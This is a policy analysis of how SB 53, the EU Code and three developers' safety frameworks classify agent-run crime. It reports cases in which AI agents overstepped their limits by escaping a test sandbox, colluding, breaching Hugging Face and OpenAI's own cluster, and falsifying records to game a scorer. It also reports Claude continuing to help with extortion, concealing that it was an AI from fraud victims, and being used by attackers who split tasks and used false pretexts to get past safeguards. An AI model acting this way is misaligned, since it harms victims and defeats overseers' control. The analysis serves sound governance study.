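OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines the EU's four categories with California's figures, but it omits the serious injuries that California counts alongside deaths. It splits California's clause on unsupervised conduct between two categories. Cyberattacks go under cyber offence, with no condition about supervision, while "autonomous conduct" that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft goes under loss of control.

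OpenAI, like the EU, defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An agent that defrauds pensioners exactly as its owner instructed is under control by that definition. But because its autonomous conduct would be theft if a human did it, OpenAI puts it in the loss-of-control category, which is meant for agents that disobey.

OpenAI rates models on three tiers for cyber offence. The upper two closely follow the High and Critical levels of its Preparedness Framework. The lowest includes help with "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" that use known methods, which extends the scale to more ordinary kinds of crime. At the top tier, a model can direct a whole campaign itself. Greater autonomy therefore raises a model's tier but does not determine whether the cyber offence category applies.

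The tiers for loss of control fit agent-run crime less well, because they measure general skill and the ability to deceive overseers. A Tier 2 model can hide flaws in software that survive expert review. A Tier 3 model can avoid detection while it carries out long plans, and can acquire resources despite efforts to stop it, an ability close to the replication that OpenAI otherwise only studies. No tier measures extortion or theft, so if a model ran large scams for its customers without deceiving OpenAI, the tiers would measure only its general skill. OpenAI says these tiers are still exploratory, except for risks from AI self-improvement.

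Harmful manipulation has no worked-out tiers, and OpenAI addresses it mainly through monitoring after release.

OpenAI must test a covered model before deployment and may not deploy it if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It also documents why it considers the risk acceptable and what could change that judgement. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the compliance document does not assign specific safeguards to each tier.

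OpenAI's document covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. California more broadly requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. An employee who directed an internal model to work on a huge theft could fall under the law without clearly falling under OpenAI's document.

Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic also listed harmful manipulation. The company sorts its models' abilities in these areas into tiers and describes its safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it responds to safety incidents.

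SB 53 partly fills the gap in Anthropic's voluntary policy. Anthropic dropped cyber operations from that policy in February 2026, but its compliance framework already covered them, and SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Anthropic can still change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Anthropic's proposal for a national standard in federal law would draw the line differently. It lists CBRN harms and "harms from misaligned model autonomy" among the serious risks that developers should address. The second category fits a model that steals on its own initiative better than one that steals for a customer, whereas California's clause can cover both.

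Google DeepMind does not appear to have written a separate compliance document. A GovAI team member tentatively welcomes this in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and considers Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate documents unnecessary. A single framework makes it easier to see which promises apply to a model, but separate documents let a company meet a broad legal duty without weakening a narrower policy that it takes more seriously.

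Google DeepMind therefore still sorts risks by intent and deals with loss of control mainly through its levels for misalignment and AI research. It also aims to tell the authorities if a model reaches a Critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

The table shows where four cases would most naturally fall, assuming the damage is large enough.

| Case | California | EU Code | OpenAI's compliance document | Google DeepMind |
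|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker directs an attack step by step with a model's help | Outside the definition | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Misuse |
| A hacker starts an attack and leaves it to agents | Unsupervised conduct, on the broader reading | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Misuse |
| A fraudster starts a scam and leaves it to agents | Unsupervised conduct, on the broader reading | No clear category | Loss of control | Misuse, possibly as manipulation |
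| An agent escapes its developer's control and attacks others unprompted | Unsupervised conduct and evading control | Loss of control and cyber offence | Loss of control and cyber offence | Misalignment |

### Starting a campaign and leaving it to agents

SB 53 does not define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether a person who starts a campaign and then leaves it to agents has meaningfully supervised it.

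On the broader reading, giving an agent its instructions does not count as oversight, intervention or supervision, because those are things a person does while the work is going on. A manager who gives a clear order and then goes on holiday has not supervised the job. The word "meaningful" also suggests that the clause can still apply when a person has some involvement, such as glancing at a daily total of stolen money.

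The structure of the definition supports this reading. SB 53 has a separate clause for models that evade the control of their developer or user. If the clause on unsupervised conduct applied only when no person was behind the crime, it would overlap heavily with that clause, adding little beyond cases such as an agent with wide permissions that does something criminal without evading anyone. The legislature's concern about malicious uses also supports including people who send agents out to commit crimes.

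On the narrower reading, the person's role at the start is enough to exclude the campaign from the clause. Someone who chooses the victims, sets the limits and keeps the power to stop the agents has arguably exercised oversight, even if they never use that power. The clause applies only when meaningful oversight, intervention and supervision are all absent, so any one of them would exclude the campaign.

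The phrase "if the conduct had been committed by a human" gives this reading some further support. It makes most sense for a crime with no human culprit, because when a thief uses an agent to steal, a human has already committed theft. But the phrase may just be a convenient way to describe what the model does, and it does not apply to cyberattacks, which the clause names directly.

Policy groups' summaries of California's law do not settle where agent-run misuse falls, because they describe autonomous action, and an agent can act autonomously whether or not somebody gave it the goal. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) refers to "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks", and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* refers to models that autonomously carry out harmful actions at scale.

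The broader reading is more convincing when the person really does leave, because the narrower reading would count an absent criminal's power to stop the agents as human oversight, even though that power protects nobody. Cases are harder when the person returns to approve a ransom demand or choose the next target. These are real interventions, and they might take the attack outside the definition without making it any less harmful.

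The uncertainty matters less when a developer assesses a model before release. If the model can run an unsupervised attack that causes a billion dollars in damage, the developer can foresee that some users will let it do so, and must consider that risk even if other users would supervise the model. The uncertainty matters more after an attack, when the developer has to decide whether to report it and may see what the agents did without knowing whether anyone was watching them.

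Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, a maximum that legislators cut from $10 million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a developer's own framework.

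Most agent-run crime would not be reportable on either reading. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts as a critical safety incident only after it passes the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. But a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count before it has harmed anyone, if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

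SB 53 also requires developers to report a "loss of control" that causes a single death or injury, but it does not define the term. If a hacker's agents shut down a hospital's systems and one patient died, the developer's duty to report could depend on whether "loss of control" covers agents that followed the hacker's instructions.

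## Campaigns that people ordered and AI agents carried out

The best-documented agent-run misuse campaigns used Anthropic's Claude models, so most of what the public knows about them comes from Anthropic. The company could see what the attackers asked for and what Claude did, which victims and the police usually can't. But it saw only the parts of each operation that ran through its own products, and it seldom reports what the victims lost.

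### Data extortion against 17 organisations

In mid-2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal confidential data and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal took medical records, bank details and export-controlled defence documents, and demanded Bitcoin ransoms of $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic doesn't say how many victims paid.

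Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped break into networks and decided which data to take. It then studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a threatening note. The criminal set the goal and gave Claude a file of preferred methods, but Claude could depart from them. Anthropic does not say what percentage of the work Claude did.

Anthropic has described the criminal's role in different ways. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*). But in November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described people in the earlier case as "very much in the loop". Both descriptions could be accurate if the criminal kept giving directions while Claude carried out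 the steps. The difference would matter under California's supervision test.

The criminal told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. That may explain why Claude helped to break into networks, but Claude also helped with a ransom note, which an honest tester wouldn't need, so it kept helping after the purpose should have been obvious. Anthropic doesn't explain how it discovered the campaign. It banned the accounts, shared technical details with its partners and began building a classifier for this kind of activity.

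### Espionage against about 30 targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a more ambitious operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, in which the group took login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate the damage.

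The group's software divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen credentials on sensitive systems, and deciding what data to take.

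The attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company worked out how far the operation extended, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not explain what it counted. It gives the agents' share as a percentage of "tactical" work but the people's share, 10–20%, as a percentage of "total effort", which could also include choosing targets and building the attack software. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The person accounted for at most about 14% of the working time but had a much larger share of the control, because the break-in could not go ahead without their approval.

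Anthropic also found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. If they did some of that checking outside Claude, Anthropic would not have seen it and would have underestimated the human share of the work.

Outsiders have little evidence for checking these figures. The November report does not list internet addresses or files from the attack that other organisations could look for in their own records, although Anthropic published such lists for many of its 2026 cases. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, has an entry on the operation, but it closely follows Anthropic's account, so it adds little independent support. MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible and describes the group as having a "likely China nexus".

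The uncertainty doesn't much affect whether this counts as agent-run misuse. Even if the agents did only 60% of the work, they planned and carried out most of the steps towards a goal that people had set. The uncertainty matters more for predicting the next campaign, since a group that needs people to check every result can't expand as easily as one that doesn't.

### Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

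Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes the strongest case from that year. Anthropic disrupted several clusters of criminals that it suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One affiliate broke into an online software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's business customers. AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in the operation, which also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

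Other affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They posted the data on a public website to pressure the company into paying. They also broke into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. At another company, they used a single stolen token to gain full control of its cloud systems in about three hours.

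The criminals typically gave the agents a general goal and let them work out the details, often without themselves understanding the victim's systems. People still chose targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic doesn't describe how it detected these groups or give a total for the victims' losses.

The affiliates also stole some victims' keys for paid AI services, then used those victims' accounts to run further attacks. They used one stolen key for about three weeks. Account bans and identity checks, normally the main tools against misuse, work poorly here because the account belongs to an innocent customer.

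Anthropic's report on a Russian-linked espionage group gives more detail about the targets and describes closer human direction. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly Ukrainian and European ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone companies. It stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products recognised it, while people chose the individual targets and refined the agents' instructions.

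Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that people were often overseers rather than hands-on operators. But Anthropic stresses that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". In several of its most serious cases, a person directed every step. Agents make attacks cheaper and let a criminal run more of them at once, but a well-supervised attack on an important target can do more damage than an unsupervised attack on a minor one.

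### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Governments began to report agent-run attacks more often in autumn 2026. On 19 November, the European Commission confirmed that it had detected an "AI-generated" campaign against its systems on 22 October. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission probably caused some of the disruption itself by taking several applications offline as a precaution (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*).

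Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had traced the attack to Artex, a free tool that directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. It is intended for authorised security tests. The Commission has not said who attacked it, which AI model they used or how much of the work people did. The case is good evidence that agent-run attacks reach major institutions, but too little is known about it to place it under a particular developer's framework.

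On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It said attackers were combining tools such as Artex with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency had not seen them exploit any new kinds of weakness, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The tools were easy to notice because they generated so much traffic, although later versions might be stealthier.

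Three weeks earlier, the NCSC was still describing the rise mainly as a future one. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that software companies were finding many more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in their exploitation. The two statements are compatible because attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses more often without using the newly discovered ones. In its annual review, the NCSC similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

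US agencies have described the same trend. The FBI warned of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December. It said that such campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

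None of these statements gives a number of incidents, so readers can't tell how many attacks were agent-run in the stricter sense that agents did most of the work. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites reporting that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools. It also cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after GitHub stopped hosting the software in October. Some panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count shows how widely the tool spread rather than how many crimes people committed with it.

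Anthropic gives one firm figure from an earlier period, the 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and included in a study of cyber misuse. This is not a count of campaigns either, because one group may use many accounts, and some banned users may only have asked for advice.

### Where the hacking campaigns fall under the voluntary frameworks

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A campaign that did modest damage can still show that a model has reached a threshold, because a more ambitious attacker could use the same abilities to do worse. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks don't cover Claude, so applying them here means supposing that one of those companies' own models had done the same work.

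Under OpenAI's framework, all three campaigns belong in Cybersecurity, a Tracked Category, regardless of who directed the steps. The category's High threshold covers models that can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. The extortion campaign probably doesn't show this level of ability, since the criminal looked for easy targets and remained involved. The espionage campaign comes closer because the agents found and exploited weaknesses in major organisations' systems, but most attempts apparently failed and people had to remove false results.

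The ShinyHunters case is the best candidate for OpenAI's High level. Agents did nearly all the work of taking data from a commercial software provider and its customers, though Anthropic doesn't say how well defended these targets were. OpenAI began treating its models as High in February 2026, so any new OpenAI model used for this crime should already have had protections against misuse.

The harm is far below what OpenAI calls severe. If all 17 victims of the 2025 extortion had paid $500,000 each, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million. Reaching OpenAI's minimum of about $200 billion would take about 23,500 campaigns of this size.

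Ransoms are only part of the cost, since victims also have to repair their systems and deal with the people whose records they lost. But even if the total cost were 100 times the ransoms, it would be $850 million, or about 0.4% of OpenAI's $200 billion minimum. The largest sum Anthropic mentions in its 2026 hacking cases is the $1.5–2.5 million that a Russian-speaking criminal sought for one victim's data. To reach OpenAI's minimum, 80,000 victims would each have to pay $2.5 million. Anthropic reports no deaths or injuries in any of these campaigns.

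Google DeepMind would classify all three campaigns as misuse in the cyber domain because people intended the harm. The company's only cyber threshold requires that a model could add severe harm, and none of the campaigns clearly shows this. The thefts may well have done significant harm, but no Tracked level covers significant harm in this domain.

The company's focus on uplift also affects how much each case counts. A state-sponsored group already has skilled hackers, so agents may mostly save it time. A lone criminal who could not otherwise have attacked 17 organisations gains more, even though the targets are less important. The extortion campaign resembled the opportunistic attacks covered by a threshold in Google DeepMind's original framework. Under the current version, a model with this ability would need only the company's ordinary protections, unless other tests showed it was near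 or above the Critical level.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for any of the three. During the 2025 campaigns, the policy still listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, and the espionage operation was the kind of large intrusion that the list mentioned. Anthropic responded through its usage policy by banning accounts, improving detection and adding new classifiers.

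### Where they fall under the law

All three campaigns are cyber offence under the EU's categories, and OpenAI's compliance document classifies them the same way. Even the extortion case would fit that document's lowest tier, although it might not show that a model had reached High under OpenAI's main framework.

California's law took effect in January 2026, so it did not apply to the two 2025 campaigns. If it had applied, its clause on unsupervised attacks would probably not have covered the espionage operation, because people approved the important steps. The extortion case would depend on which of Anthropic's descriptions is more accurate. The clause might apply if Claude ran the whole operation with only general instructions, but not if the criminal was closely involved.

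The ShinyHunters case is the closest match. Anthropic includes it among operations that ran "with minimal human input or supervision", which is similar to California's wording. However, minimal supervision might still be meaningful if a person reviewed the results at the right moment. Anthropic also has not reported losses anywhere near California's $1 billion threshold for a single incident. The state might treat the theft from 200 customers as one incident because it began with one break-in, but they would have to lose an average of $5 million each to reach the threshold.

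On the known facts, therefore, none of the three campaigns would have counted as a reportable catastrophe under California law. Developers would still have to manage the foreseeable risk of much larger attacks of the same kind.

### A dating fraud without hacking

Agents can also carry out crimes that don't involve hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that an app studio based in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 100 per known target. Users had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting after they used up their allowance.

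People designed the apps, wrote the instructions and collected the money, while Claude ran the personas' conversations by itself. The studio told Claude never to reveal that it was an AI and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. Paid workers handled the video calls and other tasks that would make the apps look genuine. The apps had about three AI personas for every real person. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the overall work Claude did or how much money users lost.

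The fraud was hard to detect from individual conversations because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app. In a few cases, including when users said they were seriously ill or in distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. It says its general checks for account abuse often catch operations like this one because such operations use networks that resell access to its models.

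None of OpenAI's Tracked Categories covers this operation, because it involved no hacking, weapons or AI research. Autonomous replication doesn't fit well either, because the studio rather than the model kept the business running. Long-range Autonomy is a closer match, but the conversations fall far short of the severe attack in its definition. OpenAI would have to rely on usage rules, refusals and account bans to deal with the fraud.

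Google DeepMind would call it misuse and might consider it under the harmful manipulation threshold. Claude influenced what people believed and how they spent their money, but a paid dating chat is not obviously one of the "high stakes" situations the threshold requires, and there is no evidence of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no category for fraud, so only the company's usage policy applies.

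Under California's law, taking money by falsely claiming that users were talking to people might count as theft by false pretence. The personas ran without anyone supervising each conversation, although the studio's written instructions and paid workers could count as meaningful oversight. But 25,000 people would have to lose an average of more than $40,000 each to pass the law's $1 billion threshold, and $8 million each to reach OpenAI's minimum for severe harm. The fraud has no clear category under the EU Code.

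If the fraud counts as theft, OpenAI's compliance document would classify it as loss of control. No tier in that category measures fraud, so the classification would not lead to any particular safeguard.

The table applies each set of rules as though it covered the models involved. It also applies California's law to the 2025 cases, although that law was not yet in force.

| Rules | Extortion, 2025 | Espionage, 2025 | ShinyHunters theft, 2026 | Dating fraud, 2026 | Is the known harm large enough? | Safeguards that follow |
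|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Cybersecurity; High doubtful | Cybersecurity; High arguable | Cybersecurity; High likely | No Tracked Category | No, far below severe harm | Misuse safeguards and secure weights if the model is High; usage rules for the fraud |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Cyber misuse; Critical level not shown | Cyber misuse; Critical level not shown | Cyber misuse; Critical level not shown | Possibly manipulation; Critical level not shown | Not severe; perhaps significant, but no Tracked level applies | Ordinary protections, unless other tests put the model near or above a Critical level |
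| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No threshold; cyber then under investigation | No threshold; cyber then under investigation | No threshold | No threshold | No, far below catastrophe | None from the policy; bans, monitoring and classifiers under other rules |
| California's SB 53 | Depends on the criminal's role | Probably supervised | Possibly unsupervised | Possibly unsupervised theft | No known loss near $1 billion | No incident report; larger foreseeable risks still need managing |
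| EU Code of Practice | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | No clear category | Depends on the provider's assessment of systemic risk | Risk assessment and mitigation for cyber offence; none specifically for fraud |

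## Attacks that no one ordered, and orders that agents exceeded

In the extortion, espionage and fraud campaigns, a person chose the goal and agents worked towards it. But in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The agents had no permission to use the internet or contact each other. OpenAI had reduced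 the models' refusals and turned off the classifiers that block hacking in its products to see the most the models could do (OpenAI, 2026).

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving each other messages, reached the internet and eventually got into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

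Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

OpenAI first said the agents wanted the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many agents had already worked out their flags by a shortcut, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

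The investigation had some serious limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the research model themselves. They had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records of about 1,300 agents, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They did not notice the model lying but could not rule out that it had. The basic numbers are probably sound, because the investigators could check messages against the records of the agents that sent them. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

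OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". It blames the incident on the models' habit of cheating, their persistence on hopeless tasks, their unauthorised communication and their readiness to adopt each other's goals. It also blames itself for leaving out protections that its customers' models had. In a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

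OpenAI also had earlier warnings. One of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

### Why the intrusion is hard to classify

The intrusion was a cyberattack, and hacking is an ability OpenAI tracks. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that if a foreign state had done the same thing, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage."

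But no hostile person was behind the attack. OpenAI's staff had asked the models to hack test software, not Hugging Face. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, it was therefore misalignment if the agents knowingly caused harm, and a mistake if they lacked some important fact. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complicated forms of cheating. Both findings point to misalignment, because the harm came from the models and their training.

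The agents also influenced each other. Of the 533 agents using the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then took another agent's post of "GO", with a six-minute deadline, as permission. Other agents refused to take part, so the same model could behave differently depending on what it had read and how it reasoned. Mowshowitz had objected in 2025 that OpenAI's division between malicious users and misaligned models left out dangers that arise among many interacting agents, and this incident is a good example of them.

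The timing of OpenAI's safeguard requirements is also a problem. For a model rated High in cyber capability, the triggers are external deployment and large-scale internal use, which don't fit a research evaluation well, even one with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only at the Critical level. Whether the framework required stronger safeguards for the test therefore depended largely on whether the research model was Critical.

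### Had the research model reached Critical?

Several experts thought the model had reached the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said the model looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this, because the agents had worked independently for days and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

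Johnson acknowledged that one of the two criteria for Critical leaves room for dispute. That criterion requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many critical systems, and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind. One AI platform and parts of OpenAI's own network also probably don't count as "many" critical systems.

The experts' case is stronger on the other criterion, which requires a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. The agents planned the whole attack themselves, and OpenAI wrote in July that the incident showed models could "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems". OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, or that the attack showed what hundreds of agents could do together rather than what one could do. I don't find the second argument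 convincing, because an attacker with enough money could run hundreds of copies too.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It promised a technical report and later said it would review its findings under the Preparedness Framework. In September, it described Astra, which was not involved in the attack, as the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given the research model that rating. By then the rating would have changed little, because OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access.

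An earlier rating would have mattered much more, but OpenAI was running the evaluation partly to find out how capable the model was, so safeguards that depended on the result could not protect the evaluation itself. OpenAI has since addressed part of this problem by requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained by reinforcement learning or evaluated with tools, whatever its eventual rating.

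The experts also revived a dispute from February 2026, when some claimed that OpenAI had skipped the misalignment safeguards its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only when a model combined strong hacking with long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. Johnson argued in July that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy. He seems right, since the agents kept working for days without human direction. But Long-range Autonomy is only a Research Category, with no threshold, so OpenAI had made a required safeguard depend on an ability it had no fixed standard for measuring.

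### The intrusion under the other two frameworks

Google DeepMind's framework would treat the attack as misalignment, since its misuse section covers "threat actors" and none were involved. The attack would still be useful evidence about misuse, because a model that can break into a company by itself could also do so for a criminal. Staff would therefore have to consider whether the model had reached the Critical level for cyber.

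The research model might also reach Google DeepMind's Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. The agents worked out much about how OpenAI was testing them, and they looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries. These were small, obvious experiments, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Even so, a company whose agents had done this would find it hard to rule out that they could seriously undermine human control. Reaching the level would not have required deployment safeguards for the test, however, because Google DeepMind requires them only for external use and high-risk internal use.

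Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the attack on Hugging Face could count only under misalignment. That threshold describes sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and an attack on an outside platform is some distance from that. The agents came closer between 13 and 19 July, when they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Agents with that access might be able to interfere with safety research or copy a model out of the company, both of which are among Anthropic's concerns. Under Anthropic's policy, the attack on OpenAI would probably matter more than the one on Hugging Face that made the news.

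Anthropic would also treat the whole episode as evidence about its model's tendencies, as it did in its August report with Mythos 5's attacks on real targets.

### Reporting rules and California's suit

According to KQED, California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because it caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic losses and because the law excludes safety evaluations like this one. That exclusion may not apply, however, since it covers deception during a test designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. If the agents' tampering counted as deceiving OpenAI to get around its monitoring, and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the state might argue that OpenAI had to report it.

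The EU's rules may also have a gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting duties may not cover the research model, even though that model did most of the work in the breach.

State officials have relied on other powers. A coalition of 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show they were under control (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

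A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said the case was without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and failed to monitor its experiments properly. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant,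 and any profits from the alleged violations. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give it detailed information about all the incidents, Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

OpenAI's spokesperson said California's suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

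This kind of lawsuit does not depend much on whether an attack was misuse or misalignment. The court has to consider what OpenAI knew, what precautions it took and what it told the public. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and the warnings in May and June support that argument.

### When a lawful goal leads to a crime

The same thing could happen with an ordinary customer. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to find out what a competitor charges, and the agent breaks into the competitor's customer database, which the manager didn't want it to do.

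Google DeepMind would call this misalignment, provided the agent knew it had no right to enter. If the agent had found a password in a shared folder and reasonably believed it was allowed to use it, Shah and colleagues would call the break-in a mistake. OpenAI would treat the break-in as a possible alignment failure. One argument OpenAI accepts under its framework is that a model reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm, but that would not work here because the manager never mentioned hacking. OpenAI would need to show that the model avoids crimes without being told to, or that the company's monitoring would stop them.

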